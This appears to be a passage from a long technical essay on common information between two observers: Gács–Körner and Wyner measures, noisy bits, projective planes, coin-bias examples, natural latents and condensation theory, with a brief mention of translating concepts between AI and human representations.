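If the line improves until it makes one error in a thousand, the mutual information rises to 0.989 bits and C rises to 0.999. K stays at 0 because all four pairs are still possible. K jumps to 1 only when the line makes no errors.

For practical purposes, Alice and Bob already shared a bit before the jump. At p = 0.001, a copy of X has a total error of 0.011 bits under either definition. Wyner's hidden bit has a stochastic total error of 0.010 bits, so its randomness barely reduces the error. K = 0 rules out perfect agreement, but here it does not mean that Alice and Bob have little in common.

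*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* describes two attempts to relax the definition. In one, Salamatian and colleagues allow Bob some uncertainty about Alice's function by requiring H(f(X)|Y) ≤ δ for a chosen δ. For the noisy bit, the largest such function has zero entropy until δ reaches h(p), and then it has 1 bit. The jump remains, but its location now depends on the amount of noise. At p = 0.001, a tolerance of 0.0115 bits is enough for the function to have the full 1 bit.

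Kleinman and colleagues let W be random and require X and Y to give the same probabilities for it, which lets them search for W with a neural network in continuous data. But when X and Y take finitely many values, a random W captures no more than a deterministic one. The condition requires exact redundancy, so W can add nothing to the component label, and their measure is also 0 for the noisy bit. Randomness in W helps only if some error is also allowed.

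### Why more samples do not help

Suppose Alice observes X₁ to Xₙ and Bob observes Y₁ to Yₙ over n independent rounds. Alice computes one bit U from all her observations, and Bob computes one bit V from all of his. Each bit must be fair, since otherwise both could always answer 0. Averaging over many rounds usually reduces noise, and the question is whether it also reduces how often U and V must disagree.

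If both report the first bit of their record, they disagree with probability p. Witsenhausen proved in *On Sequences of Pairs of Dependent Random Variables* (1975) that no choice of functions does better, however large n is. This is stronger than what Gács and Körner showed, which is that they cannot extract shared bits at a positive rate with vanishing disagreement. For the noisy bit, they cannot reliably extract even one fair bit from a million rounds.

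The proof uses maximal correlation, which measures how well any function of X can track any function of Y:

ρₘ(X;Y) = sup E[f(X)g(Y)],

where f(X) and g(Y) have mean 0 and variance 1, and E is the average. For finitely many values, it equals 1 exactly when K is positive, because two functions with a correlation of 1 are the same variable. For a pair of fair bits there is little choice. Up to a change of sign, f and g must code the bits as +1 and −1, so the maximal correlation is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. That is 0.8 at p = 0.1 and 0.998 at p = 0.001. Unlike K, it reveals that the second pair nearly has a common part.

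The important fact is that extra independent rounds do not increase the maximal correlation. For the noisy bit, a short argument shows why.

1. With the bits coded as +1 and −1, one can write any function of Alice's n bits as a weighted sum of products, such as X₁, X₂X₅ or X₁X₃X₄, plus a constant. The same holds for Bob.
2. A product of k of Alice's bits has correlation 0.8^k with the product of the same k bits on Bob's side, and none with any other product.
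3. U and V are fair, so their constant terms are zero, and every remaining product contains at least one bit. So every pair of matching terms shrinks by a factor of 0.8 or less.
4. The squared weights on each side add up to 1, because U and V have variance 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the correlation between U and V is therefore at most 0.8.
5. The correlation between two fair bits is 1 − 2P(U ≠ V). So they disagree with probability at least 0.1.

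Products of many bits are the most sensitive to noise. If Alice and Bob each report the parity of two bits, they disagree 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote also increases disagreement, to 13.6 per cent with three bits and towards 20.5 per cent as the number of bits grows. Voting removes noise when someone sends the same bit repeatedly, but here each round has a new bit, so the vote is often close and a few errors can change the result. Private coins do not help either, because a coin that only Alice sees is uncorrelated with anything Bob has.

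Alice and Bob can agree more often if their bits are lopsided, but such bits carry less information. If each reports 1 only when their first two bits are both 1, they disagree 9.5 per cent of the time, but each reports 1 in only a quarter of cases. Yu and Tan survey the general problem of finding the rules that agree most often, given a fixed limit on how often each observer may report 1. They treat it as a refinement of K, since K is zero for this source and most others of interest and does not show how similar the observers' data are.

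### The three errors as a region

One can avoid the jump in K by keeping track of all three errors at once. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012), in *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*, did this thirteen years before Wentworth and Lorell's paper. They call the triple

(I(W;Y|X), I(W;X|Y), I(X;Y|W))

the tension of X and Y given W. These are exactly the three errors of a stochastic natural latent. The "region of tension" contains every triple that some W achieves, together with every triple whose entries are all at least as large. Their interest was in cryptography. When two parties exchange messages, the region for what they have seen can only grow towards zero, which limits how efficiently they can securely turn one kind of correlated data into another.

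The region contains the point (0,0,0) exactly when an exact natural latent exists. The noisy bit's region does not contain it, but meets the three axes at 0.469, 0.469 and 0.531. A copy of Y reaches the first of these points, a copy of X the second, and a constant the third. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran prove that, for any X and Y, deterministic functions can reach the points where the region's boundary meets the axes. The boundary always meets the third axis at I − K. When the third error is zero, the smallest sum of the first two is C − I.

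The region is also convex, because one can toss an independent coin to choose between two variables and record the result as part of W. For example, recording a copy of X or a copy of Y with equal probability gives redundancy errors of 0.234 each, the same total as a copy of X alone. The hidden bit has errors of only 0.171 each, so its advantage comes from more than switching at random between the two copies.

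Unlike K, the region changes continuously with the joint distribution. If two distributions of the noisy bit differ by at most ε in the probability of any event, adding 2h(ε) + ε to each entry of a triple for one gives a triple for the other. Going from a perfect line to p = 0.001 changes no probability by more than 0.001, so the theorem guarantees that some variable has all three errors below 0.024 bits. A copy of X does better than this, but the guarantee also covers small disturbances of more complicated data, where it may be hard to see which variable to copy.

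Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran give the redundancy errors a practical meaning by imagining a genie who sees both records and can send each observer a separate message. If the genie sends Alice I(W;Y|X) bits per round and Bob I(W;X|Y), they can agree, with high probability, on a string that can stand in for W over many rounds. When W is the hidden bit, the genie sends each of them 0.171 bits per round, and they can agree on a string that carries 0.873 bits per round about their data and accounts for almost all of the dependence between their records. If the messages shrink to a negligible number of bits per round, the amount they can agree on falls to K, which is zero.

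## A point and a line through it

With the nearly noiseless telephone line, K was zero even though a copy of Alice's bit worked very well as a shared variable. Other pairs have a lot of mutual information but no good shared variable. In the standard example, Alice gets a point and Bob gets a line through it.

A projective plane is a set of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. The smallest is the Fano plane, with seven points and seven lines. Each line has three points, and each point is on three lines. If we number the points 1 to 7, the lines can be

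123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356.

A dealer picks uniformly at random from the 21 pairs of a line and a point on it, then tells Alice only the point X and Bob only the line Y. For example, Alice might hear "4" and Bob "246".

X and Y each have log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits of entropy. Once Alice knows her point, only three lines remain possible, so she has log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty about Bob's line. The mutual information is the difference, I = log₂(7/3) = 1.22 bits. But K is zero. Any two points lie on a common line, so the graph of possible pairs has only one component, and the only thing Alice and Bob can both compute is a constant.

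### An exact mediator must carry a whole point

Wyner's C, the least information an exact mediator can carry about the pair, is log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits here. The proof uses only the rule that any two distinct points lie on exactly one line.

1. X and Y are independent given W = w. So every point that is still possible given w must lie on every line that is still possible. Otherwise some pair that the dealer never picks would have positive probability.
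2. Two different points lie on only one common line. So if w leaves two or more points possible, it leaves only one line. Either the point or the line is therefore fixed.
3. Whichever is fixed, the other has at most three possible values, so H(X,Y|W) is at most log₂ 3.
4. The pair has log₂ 21 bits of entropy, so W carries at least log₂ 21 − log₂ 3 = log₂ 7 bits about it.

A copy of X carries exactly this much, so C = log₂ 7. This is as large as C can be.

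Step 1 depends on the 28 zeros in the seven-by-seven table of probabilities. Braun and colleagues point out that arguments based only on the positions of zeros are useless for tables that have none. The same shortcut therefore does not work for the noisy bit, whose table has no zeros.

An exact mediator explains all of the dependence between the point and the line. In the Fano plane, its smallest possible total error is C − I = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. A constant explains none of the dependence, but its total error is lower, at 1.22 bits.

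### Partial explanations do not help either

A variable that explains some of the dependence might still do better. One candidate is a bit that records whether Alice's point is on the line 123. Alice can compute this bit exactly, but Bob usually can't. Unless his line is 123 itself, it contains one point of 123 and two other points, so he assigns a probability of one third to Alice's point being on 123.

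Another candidate is a blurred copy of Alice's point. It equals her point with probability 4/7, one of the other two points on Bob's line with probability 2/7, and one of the four points off his line with probability 1/7. The table gives the errors in bits.

| Variable W | I(X;Y\|W) | I(W;Y\|X) | I(W;X\|Y) | Stochastic total | Deterministic total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.222 | 0 | 0 | 1.222 | 1.222 |
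| Copy of the point | 0 | 0 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Whether the point is on 123 | 1.024 | 0 | 0.787 | 1.811 | 1.811 |
| Blurred point | 0.794 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 1.222 | 5.123 |

The blurred point has exactly the same stochastic total as the constant, and no variable has a lower one. This also takes only a few steps to prove.

1. For any W, the three stochastic errors add up to 2 log₂ 3 + 2H(X|W) + 2H(Y|W) − 3H(X,Y|W). It is therefore enough to show that 3H(X,Y) − 2H(X) − 2H(Y) is at most log₂(27/7) for every distribution on the 21 pairs, because 2 log₂ 3 − log₂(27/7) = log₂(7/3).
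2. Take any such distribution and write the probability of each point as a cube, a³. For each line, let S be the sum of a² over its three points. Jensen's and Hölder's inequalities show that 3H(X,Y) − 2H(X) − 2H(Y) is at most log₂ ΣS³, where the sum runs over the seven lines.
3. Any three non-negative numbers satisfy 7(a² + b² + c²)³ ≤ 9(a⁶ + b⁶ + c⁶) + 54(a³b³ + b³c³ + c³a³). Add this up over the seven lines. Each point is on three lines and each pair of points is on one, so the right-hand side becomes 27 times the square of the total probability, which is 27. So ΣS³ is at most 27/7.

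Randomness in W lowered the best total error for the noisy bit, but it does not do so here. The best stochastic and deterministic errors are both 1.22 bits, which is all of the mutual information.

### Larger planes

There is a projective plane for every finite field, a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. If the field has q elements, the plane has q² + q + 1 points and as many lines, with q + 1 points on each line. The Fano plane is the case q = 2. The arguments for K and C carry over unchanged:

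K = 0, I = log₂((q² + q + 1)/(q + 1)) and C = log₂(q² + q + 1).

As q grows, I stays close to log₂ q and C close to 2 log₂ q. With q = 1,024, Alice and Bob have 10 bits of mutual information, an exact mediator has to carry 20, and they still have no common function.

A constant has a lower total error than every exact mediator in these planes too, though the difference shrinks as q grows. In *Spectral Conditions for the Ingleton Inequality*, Matveev and Romashchenko (2026) conjectured a bound which implies that every W, including those between a constant and an exact mediator, has a total error of at least I minus a term of order log log q. They proved it later that year in *Beyond Mutual Information*. They call the least stochastic total error of a pair its "entanglement", which for large planes is nearly all of the mutual information.

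### Information that no string embodies

So far X and Y have been random variables, and all the quantities have been averages. This section considers a single point and a single line, written as strings of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Its complexity given a second string is the length of the shortest program that prints it with the second string as input. The mutual information of two strings is the sum of their complexities minus the complexity of the pair. The statements below hold up to terms of order log n.

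Sometimes the mutual information of two strings can be represented by a third string. Shen (2011), in *Kolmogorov complexity as a language*, gives the example of two overlapping pieces of one long random string. Their mutual information is about the length of the overlap, and the overlap is easy to compute from either piece. Ideally, we could find such a string for every pair.

No string captures the information shared by a typical point and a line through it. Let the field have 2ⁿ elements. The point and the line each have complexity 2n, and together they have complexity 3n, because once you know the line you need only n more bits to pick out a point on it. Their mutual information is therefore n bits. Suppose some string z had complexity n and were simple given the point and simple given the line. Then knowing z would reduce the complexity of the point to n, that of the line to n and that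 of the pair to 2n. About 2ⁿ points and 2ⁿ lines would be compatible with z, and they would form about 2²ⁿ incident pairs. Nearly every one of these points would then lie on nearly every one of these lines, which is impossible.

This is impossible because two distinct lines share at most one point, so M points and M lines can form only about M√M incident pairs. For example, 1,024 points and 1,024 lines have at most about 33,000 incidences, while z would require about a million. Shen also states a stronger result, that the complexity of any string z is at most twice its complexity given the point plus twice its complexity given the line. A string that is simple given the point and also simple given the line is therefore simple on its own, so it can't contain n bits of information.

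According to Razenshteyn (2011), in *Common information revisited*, Gács and Körner gave the first example of mutual information that no common string represents, and Andrej Muchnik and Romashchenko later found many more for individual strings. Romashchenko (2025), in *Algebraic Barriers to Halving Algorithmic Information Quantities in Correlated Strings*, credits Muchnik with observing that the mutual information of a point and a line is hard to "materialize".

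In *Upper semi-lattice of binary strings*, Chernov, Muchnik and colleagues rank one string below a second when the first is simple given the second. This resembles Shannon's ordering of random variables, but they construct two elements with no highest element below both, so strings may not have a single highest common part.

### Talking to each other

Although no string embodies the n bits, Alice and Bob can turn them into a secret key by talking over a public channel. Alice sends Bob n bits that pick out her point on his line. Both then know the point, which has 2n bits, but an eavesdropper has learned only n of them. Alice and Bob can extract a key of about n bits from the rest.

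Caillat-Grenier, Romashchenko and Zyavgarov (2024), in *Common information in well-mixing graphs and applications to information-theoretic cryptography*, proved that for Alice and Bob to agree on a key of n bits, one of them alone must send about n bits. Their proof treats the messages and the key as a single string w. Given w, the point and the line are independent, and they show that any such string must contain about n bits that one of the two doesn't already have. This is the argument for C applied to individual strings. Alice and Bob do end up with a shared variable, but one of them has to send a message as long as the mutual information to get it.

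If they accept a shorter key, whether they can split the communication equally depends on the field. Romashchenko shows that if the field contains a smaller field with √q elements, each can send n/2 bits and they can agree on a key of n/2 bits. If q is prime and each sends n/2 bits, the key has at most about 3n/7 bits.

The smaller field helps because the plane with 21 points, over the field of four elements, then contains copies of the Fano plane. Let W be a randomly chosen copy that includes both Alice's point and Bob's line. Knowing W narrows Bob's line from five candidates to three for Alice, and Alice's point from five to three for Bob, so each redundancy error is log₂(5/3) = 0.74 bits. Given W, the point and the line are still as dependent as in the Fano plane, which adds 1.22 bits. The total is 2.70 bits, compared with 2.07 for a constant. So this extra structure is useful for making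 keys, but it does not produce a good shared variable.

### The spectral gap

Counting common points works for lines, but a more general method uses the eigenvalues of the graph of possible pairs. The graph's matrix has a 1 for every linked pair of vertices and a 0 elsewhere. When every point has the same number of links, and likewise every line, the largest eigenvalue λ₁ depends only on those two numbers. The second largest, λ₂, measures how far the graph is from linking points and lines evenly. The spectral gap is λ₁ − λ₂. For a projective plane, λ₁ = q + 1 and λ₂ = √q, so the gap is large.

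A theorem called the expander mixing lemma relates λ₂ to shared variables. It states that the number of links between any A points and B lines differs from its expected value, which is proportional to AB, by at most λ₂√(AB). Suppose someone learns w, which narrows the possibilities to some set of points and some set of lines. Caillat-Grenier and colleagues distinguish two cases:

- If the expected number of links dominates, the points and lines that remain are linked about as sparsely as in the whole plane, so w has explained almost none of the dependence.
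- If the λ₂ term dominates, the two sets are so small that w must have added at least n bits in total to what Alice and Bob already had.

A string of at most n bits therefore carries no more information about the pair than the total of what it adds to Alice's knowledge and what it adds to Bob's, which means it contains nothing that both of them already had. *Communication Complexity of the Secret Key Agreement in Algorithmic Information Theory* (2020) had already used a large spectral gap to derive an inequality for every pair of linked vertices. *Spectral approach to the communication complexity of multi-party key agreement* (Caillat-Grenier and Romashchenko, 2023) extended the approach to keys shared by three parties.

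Matveev and Romashchenko's theorem covers many graphs besides projective planes. If the dealer picks a link uniformly at random, the total error of any W is at least the smaller of I and 2 log₂(λ₁/λ₂), up to a term of order log H(X,Y). When the graph has separate components, as in the card game, λ₂ equals λ₁ and the bound is zero, as it should be.

For such pairs, the ratio λ₂/λ₁ is also the maximal correlation from the previous section. In a projective plane it is √q/(q + 1). As q grows, this shrinks towards zero while the mutual information grows without limit. With q = 1,024, the ratio is 0.031. If Alice and Bob each compute a fair bit, the two bits must then differ at least 48.4 per cent of the time, although the pair has 10 bits of mutual information. As with the noisy bit, playing more rounds does not lower this minimum.

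### The same entropies with a shared variable

Suppose the dealer picks three random numbers a, b and c, each from 1 to q, and gives Alice a and b and Bob a and c. Each pair has 2 log₂ q bits of entropy, and the two pairs have log₂ q bits of mutual information, which for large q is almost the same as for the point and the line. But Alice and Bob both know a, which explains all of the dependence between their pairs, so K = I = C and the best total error is zero. The entropies and the mutual information therefore don't determine whether a shared variable exists.

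The best total error is never more than the smallest of I, H(X|Y) and H(Y|X), because W can always be a constant or a copy of X or Y. Matveev and Romashchenko show that, for any possible proportions between H(X), H(Y) and I, some pair comes as close to those proportions as one likes and has a best total error that falls short of this limit by only a tiny fraction of H(X,Y).

High mutual information thus guarantees a good shared variable only if it accounts for nearly all of one observer's entropy, as with the telephone line that made one error in a thousand. H(X|Y) or H(Y|X) is then small, and a copy of that observer's data can serve as the shared variable. When each observer also has a lot of information that the other lacks, as two neural networks might, even a large amount of mutual information does not imply that they share a concept, whether deterministic or random.

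## Two batches of flips of the same coin

The point and the line had a lot of mutual information but no good shared concept. Two batches of flips of the same coin have an obvious candidate, the coin's bias, which each observer can estimate but not know exactly.

A coin lands heads with probability Λ, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Alice sees 1,000 flips, X, and Bob sees another 1,000, Y. The flips are independent once Λ is known, so Λ is an exact mediator. It remains to check whether Λ is also redundant.

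### Half a bit that more flips do not remove

The order of the flips says nothing about the bias, so all of Alice's evidence is in her number of heads. It locates the bias to within about 0.016 if the coin is close to fair, and on average gives her 4.38 bits of information about it. Bob's flips would double her sample. Doubling a sample halves the variance of the estimate, and halving the variance of a bell curve lowers its entropy by

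½ log₂ 2 = ½ bit.

So I(Λ;Y|X) and I(Λ;X|Y) are both very close to half a bit. The mutual information is the information Alice's flips give about the bias minus the information they would still add if Bob's flips were already known, so I(X;Y) = 4.38 − 0.50 = 3.88 bits.

| Flips per batch | I(X;Y) | Each redundancy error | Stochastic total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
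| 1,000 | 3.88 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.86 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A constant shared variable has an error equal to the mutual information between Alice's and Bob's batches. With ten flips each, the bias has a larger error than the constant. With a million each, its error is about a ninth of the mutual information. But the bias's error never shrinks in absolute terms. Each new flip helps determine further digits of the bias, and there are always more digits that one batch leaves uncertain and two together would partly determine.

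*Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a July 2026 post, makes the same calculation for a biased die and notes that the half bit holds for any well-behaved model with one unknown parameter. A full six-sided die has five free probabilities, so each redundancy error tends to 2.5 bits. An earlier post in the same series, *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, also finds the half bit in jointly Gaussian data. If X and Y have correlation ρ, the best exact mediator has a total error of C − I = log₂(1 + ρ), which approaches 1 bit as the correlation approaches 1. The later post calls this a cliff because the error rises as the two views become more alike and drops to zero only when they are identical.

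The cliff exists for a continuous quantity, but it isn't a general law. In the telephone line example, the error went to zero as the noise did, because there was only one bit to get right.

### A third batch is a better shared variable than the bias

Suppose a third person flips the same coin 1,000 times, and let W be the number of heads. W is a worse mediator than the bias because it leaves the bias slightly uncertain, so Alice's flips still give some evidence about Bob's. But W is closer to redundant. The three batches play identical roles, so all three stochastic errors are equal, at 0.207 bits each. The total is 0.62 bits, compared with 1.00 for the bias.

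This is probably close to the best one can do. For Gaussian data, Sula and Gastpar worked out how much information a mediator needs if it may leave some dependence unexplained, and *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* turns their result into a trade-off curve. If the data still have correlation σ once W is known, the mediation error is −½ log₂(1 − σ²), and the larger redundancy error is at least

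½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + σ)).

With ρ close to 1, explaining all of the correlation (σ = 0) gives an error of half a bit on each side. The total error is lowest at σ = ½, where each error is 0.207 bits. Long batches of flips behave much like Gaussian data with ρ close to 1, and the third batch leaves a correlation of about ½.

Neither observer can compute W, the third person's count. Each has about 6 bits of uncertainty about it, so W is far from a deterministic latent. The coin's bias Λ is even further from one, because it has infinitely many digits and H(Λ|X) is infinite.

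### Rounding the bias

The natural remedy is to round. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses 1,000 and another 1,000 rolls of a die as its main example, and says that each batch approximately determines the bias "to reasonable precision". What precision is reasonable? Let V record which of several equal intervals contains the coin's bias. The errors, in bits, are approximately:

| Number of intervals | H(V\|X), same for Y | I(X;Y\|V) | Deterministic total error |
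|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a constant) | 0 | 3.88 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.94 | 3.02 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 2.03 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.70 |
| 16 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 1.56 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 2.18 |

No row makes all three errors small. When the rounding is coarse, both observers nearly always know the variable, but it explains little. Fine rounding explains nearly everything, but the bias is then often too close to a boundary for either observer to be sure of the interval.

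Alice does somewhat better if she ignores the true bias and rounds her own proportion of heads. With 16 intervals, she knows V exactly, Bob has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it, and 0.60 bits of dependence remain, for a total of 1.32. Longer batches do not reduce this total. With four times as many flips, she can use twice as many intervals, but the mutual information also rises by one bit, and the total is again about 1.3. The deterministic candidate's error is therefore about twice that of the third batch at any length, although both errors become small relative to the mutual information as the batches grow.

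If there are only finitely many possible biases, more flips do eventually help. For example, suppose a bag holds 32 coins labeled 00000 to 11111, and the chance of heads rises in equal steps from 0 for the first coin to 1 for the last. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it 200 times each for Alice and Bob. The label is an exact mediator, but after their 200 flips each of them still has about 1.7 bits of uncertainty about it, so the label's deterministic total is about 3.4 bits.

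Most of that uncertainty is in the last digits, so one can try dropping them. The first digit alone shows whether the coin favours heads, and each observer has only 0.09 bits of uncertainty about it. But it leaves about 2.0 of the 2.9 bits of mutual information unexplained, too much for a deterministic natural latent. Keeping three digits is about the best compromise, with a total error of 1.6 bits. If Alice and Bob each had a million flips, they could both determine the whole label and would not need to drop any digits.

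### A mediator determines whatever both sides know

Wentworth and Lorell ask what follows once two reasoners have a shared variable. Their main theorem is that if W is a mediator, and X alone and Y alone each determine V, then W determines V too. W therefore contains any information that can be recovered from X alone and also from Y alone.

The proof uses diagrams of conditional independence, and it covers any number of observables and allows for errors. For two observables, a few inequalities are enough.

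1. The uncertainty about V given W splits into a part that Y would not remove and a part that it would: H(V|W) = H(V|W,Y) + I(V;Y|W). The part that Y would not remove is at most H(V|Y).
2. V says no more about Y than V and X do together, so I(V;Y|W) ≤ I(X;Y|W) + I(V;Y|W,X). The last term is at most H(V|X), because V can't add more than the uncertainty that X leaves about it.
3. Therefore H(V|W) ≤ I(X;Y|W) + H(V|X) + H(V|Y).

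Wentworth and Lorell test the theorem on the coin. Let V be the median of Alice's flips, which records whether at least half of them were heads. Alice knows V exactly. Bob can usually guess it from his own flips, and is unsure only if the coin is within about 0.03 of fair. About 6 per cent of coins are that close to fair, and for those his guess is nearly 50/50, so the expected error is about 0.06 bits. The exact value of H(V|Y) is 0.058 bits.

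The bias mediates exactly, so by the theorem it must nearly determine the median. Wentworth and Lorell's general bound on H(V|Λ) counts the larger redundancy error twice, which gives about 0.12 bits. They leave the proof that 0.058 bits is enough as an exercise, and step 3 shows it, since H(V|X) is zero here. The true value of H(V|Λ) is about 0.041 bits, not far below the 0.058-bit bound.

Suppose V also mediates, which makes it a deterministic natural latent. It is then the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it, and the largest variable that can be computed from either side alone, because it determines every other such variable. Any two deterministic natural latents determine each other, so they differ only in how their values are labelled.

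With errors, all of this holds only approximately. Suppose Alice rounds the bias to 16 equal intervals and Bob does the same but puts his boundaries at the midpoints of her intervals. The theorem guarantees that her interval leaves at most 1.6 bits of uncertainty about his. It actually leaves 1 bit, because each of her intervals is split evenly between two of his. They share most of a concept of about 4 bits, but neither set of boundaries is a natural choice.

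### What Alice can guarantee about Bob

In the translation theorem, Alice doesn't know what latent variable Bob uses. She knows only that his latent, like hers, is a mediator, and that he makes the same predictions about X and Y as she does. Wentworth and Lorell show that she can be certain her latent is a function of his exactly when hers is a deterministic natural latent.

One direction follows from the theorem above, with Bob's latent as the mediator and Alice's as the variable that can be computed from X alone or from Y alone. For the other direction, Bob could choose a copy of X or a copy of Y as his latent, since each is a valid mediator. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could choose, it must be a function of X and also a function of Y, which is the redundancy condition.

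The exact bias fails this test because if Bob's "concept" is the full record of the first 1,000 flips, he cannot recover the later digits of Alice's Λ. Her 16-interval version does better because any exact mediator of Bob's leaves at most 1.02 bits of uncertainty about it. For the single bit that records whether the coin favours heads, the limit is 0.08 bits.

That single bit translates best of all, even though it is a bad mediator. The inequality in step 3 uses only the mediation error of Bob's latent and the redundancy errors of Alice's. Alice's latent has to mediate only because the theorem assumes that both models explain the data; the translation doesn't need it. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post builds on this. If an AI's latents mediate between some observations and a human's concept is redundant across those observations, one could in principle read the concept off the AI's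 latents without seeing the observations. The commenter adds that this is difficult because people often care about things that typical sensors do not come close to determining.

### Predictions that are only nearly the same

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024) shows that its conclusion can fail when their predictions are only nearly the same.

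X and Y are now a million bits each. Alice is almost sure that a channel copies X into Y, while Bob is almost sure that the channel is broken and X and Y are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of distance between distributions, is about 50 bits between theirs, since that is how much evidence it would take to bring one of them to the other's view. A copy of X is a natural latent for Alice with an error of about a billionth of a bit, and a constant is equally good for Bob, but the two latents differ by a million bits.

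A commenter objected that this may be the right behaviour, because one short paper with a decisive experiment can change how researchers divide up a whole system. Another pointed out that someone torn between two incompatible theories normally keeps a separate set of concepts for each instead of looking for one latent that suits the mixture. Two models trained on similar data may also never differ in this way. These points are reasonable, but they rely on a hope about which differences occur in practice, not on a theorem.

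The post offers a partial repair, which is to build the latent by redrawing each part of the data at random from its distribution given the rest. In the example, Alice and Bob still disagree about how often each value of this latent occurs, but what they infer about the data from a given value differs by only about 100 bits, not a million. A similar bound holds in general, though it gets worse as the number of variables grows. However, the redrawn latent is random, and *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* mentions this construction as one of the tools lost by insisting on deterministic latents.

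### Who decides where to cut the data

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the data into two parts, because the division can change which concept they share. If one gets the odd-numbered flips and the other gets the even-numbered flips, nothing changes. But if X is the first flip and Y is the other 1,999, the mutual information is at most 0.28 bits, because one flip gives at most that much information about the bias. A constant is then a fairly good natural latent, and the bias, which seemed the obvious concept, is no longer needed.

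Wentworth and Lorell meet a milder form of this problem with 1,000 rolls of a die. Their error bound grows with the number of observables, so they suggest treating the rolls as two blocks of 500 rather than as 1,000 separate observables. This is sensible for someone who already knows that the die has a bias, but two systems that have not yet found out what they have in common would need another reason to choose the same blocks.

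Wentworth and Lorell say explicitly that a natural latent may not exist, even with the same predictions and the same split. The point and the line are a clear example. In such cases the theorem still holds, but it guarantees nothing about any latent Alice could use to explain the data.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) leads to a similar kind of agreement from a different starting point. It concerns how to store information so that questions about any part of it can be answered efficiently. *Condensation*, a November 2025 introduction, compares this to an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The less text the clerk fetches in total, the more efficient the storage.

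In the formal version, the questions are "given variables" and the notebooks are latent variables. The latents tagged with a given variable must determine it exactly. The score for a set of questions is the total entropy of the latents fetched, counting only what each latent adds to those with more tags. This score is always at least the joint entropy of the answers. The condensation is perfect if the score equals that minimum for every set of questions.

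The two batches of flips have three notebooks, one for X, one for Y and one for both. If the shared notebook is empty, answering a question about one batch takes no extra bits, but answering a question about both takes 3.88 extra bits because the evidence about the bias is written down twice. If the shared notebook contains V, the bias rounded to 16 intervals, a question about one batch takes 0.51 extra bits, which is H(V|X). A question about both takes 0.90 extra bits, 0.54 because V does not fully mediate between X and Y, and 0.36 because even 2,000 flips do not determine V. The introduction names the bias as the latent that all flips of a coin share. Under this score, that latent can only be a rounded bias, since writing down the exact one would take infinitely many digits.

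*A summary of condensation* (March 2026) reports Eisenstat's result that perfect condensation requires every latent to be a function of any single given variable it contributes to, along with a set of independence conditions. With two given variables, the shared latent must be an exact deterministic natural latent. The two batches of flips have no such latent, unlike the card game, so they can't be perfectly condensed.

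If two agents both have perfect condensations of the same given variables, there is a deterministic correspondence between groups of their latents. For any set of tags, the group consists of the latent with those tags and all the latents whose tags include them. Each agent's group is a function of the other's, though the two agents may store the same information in different latents within the group. When the scores are only nearly perfect, the theorem bounds the entropy that remains in one agent's latent given a somewhat larger group of the other's, since information can leak into neighbouring latents. The summary shows that agreement between natural latents is the special case in which one latent carries every tag and there is no further structure.

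Condensation thus has no counterpart to the gap between stochastic and deterministic latents. A latent may contain randomness that the given variables do not fix, but every bit of it worsens the score. Because randomness never improves the score, the theory does not need a way to remove it, so we can learn little from it about a pair whose only good shared variable is random.

In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat loosens the requirement that one observation must be enough. In the paper's example, many dice have unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of rolls from a few of them. A large enough collection of sums reveals the biases, but no single sum reveals the bias of any die. If the dice contribute to sufficiently different observations, Eisenstat expects the latents of two agents to match one to one. Without that condition, each of one agent's latents can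 be determined from a small set of the other's. This weaker version matters for cases such as a random walk. Two agents who summarize the walk by its position at different moments can each work out the other's summary approximately, but no single moment in one summary corresponds to a single moment in the other. A follow-up, *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions*, connects these looser conditions to the original score.

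Condensation shares an important assumption with natural latents. *Condensation and relevance* (January 2026) says that both derive agreement about many abstract concepts from agreement about a few initial variables. In condensation, those variables are the questions that the agents want to answer, so two agents with different questions are not guaranteed to agree. The theory also assumes that questions may arrive in any combination, and it ignores how much computation it takes to get an answer from the notebooks.

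A good condensation doesn't always exist, either. With two fair coins and a record of whether they match, no two of the three variables share any information that could go in a joint notebook. Answering a question about all three then requires reading 3 bits from three separate notebooks, although the answer contains only 2 bits.

There is little evidence from trained models. *Elementary condensation* (April 2026) computes the score for features taken from small language models, including GPT-2, and finds that the score ranks feature-extraction methods in a sensible order. The paper does not test whether two representations with good scores contain the same concepts, which is what the theorem is about.

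## Replacing a random shared variable with a deterministic one

In the earlier examples, the best deterministic variable was never much worse than the best random one. Its total error was 1.75 times as large for the noisy bit at p = 0.1, and the same for the point and the line. For long batches of coin flips, Alice's rounded proportion of heads had about twice the error of a third batch. But X and Y can have tables of any size, and some larger table might have a random latent with very low error and no deterministic latent nearly as good.

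In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that no such table exists, and offered $500 for a proof. They wanted to show that if a stochastic natural latent has three errors of at most ε each, then some deterministic natural latent has errors of at most nε, with the same n for every pair (X,Y). They would accept an n of two or three, and would use their judgement if n was much larger.

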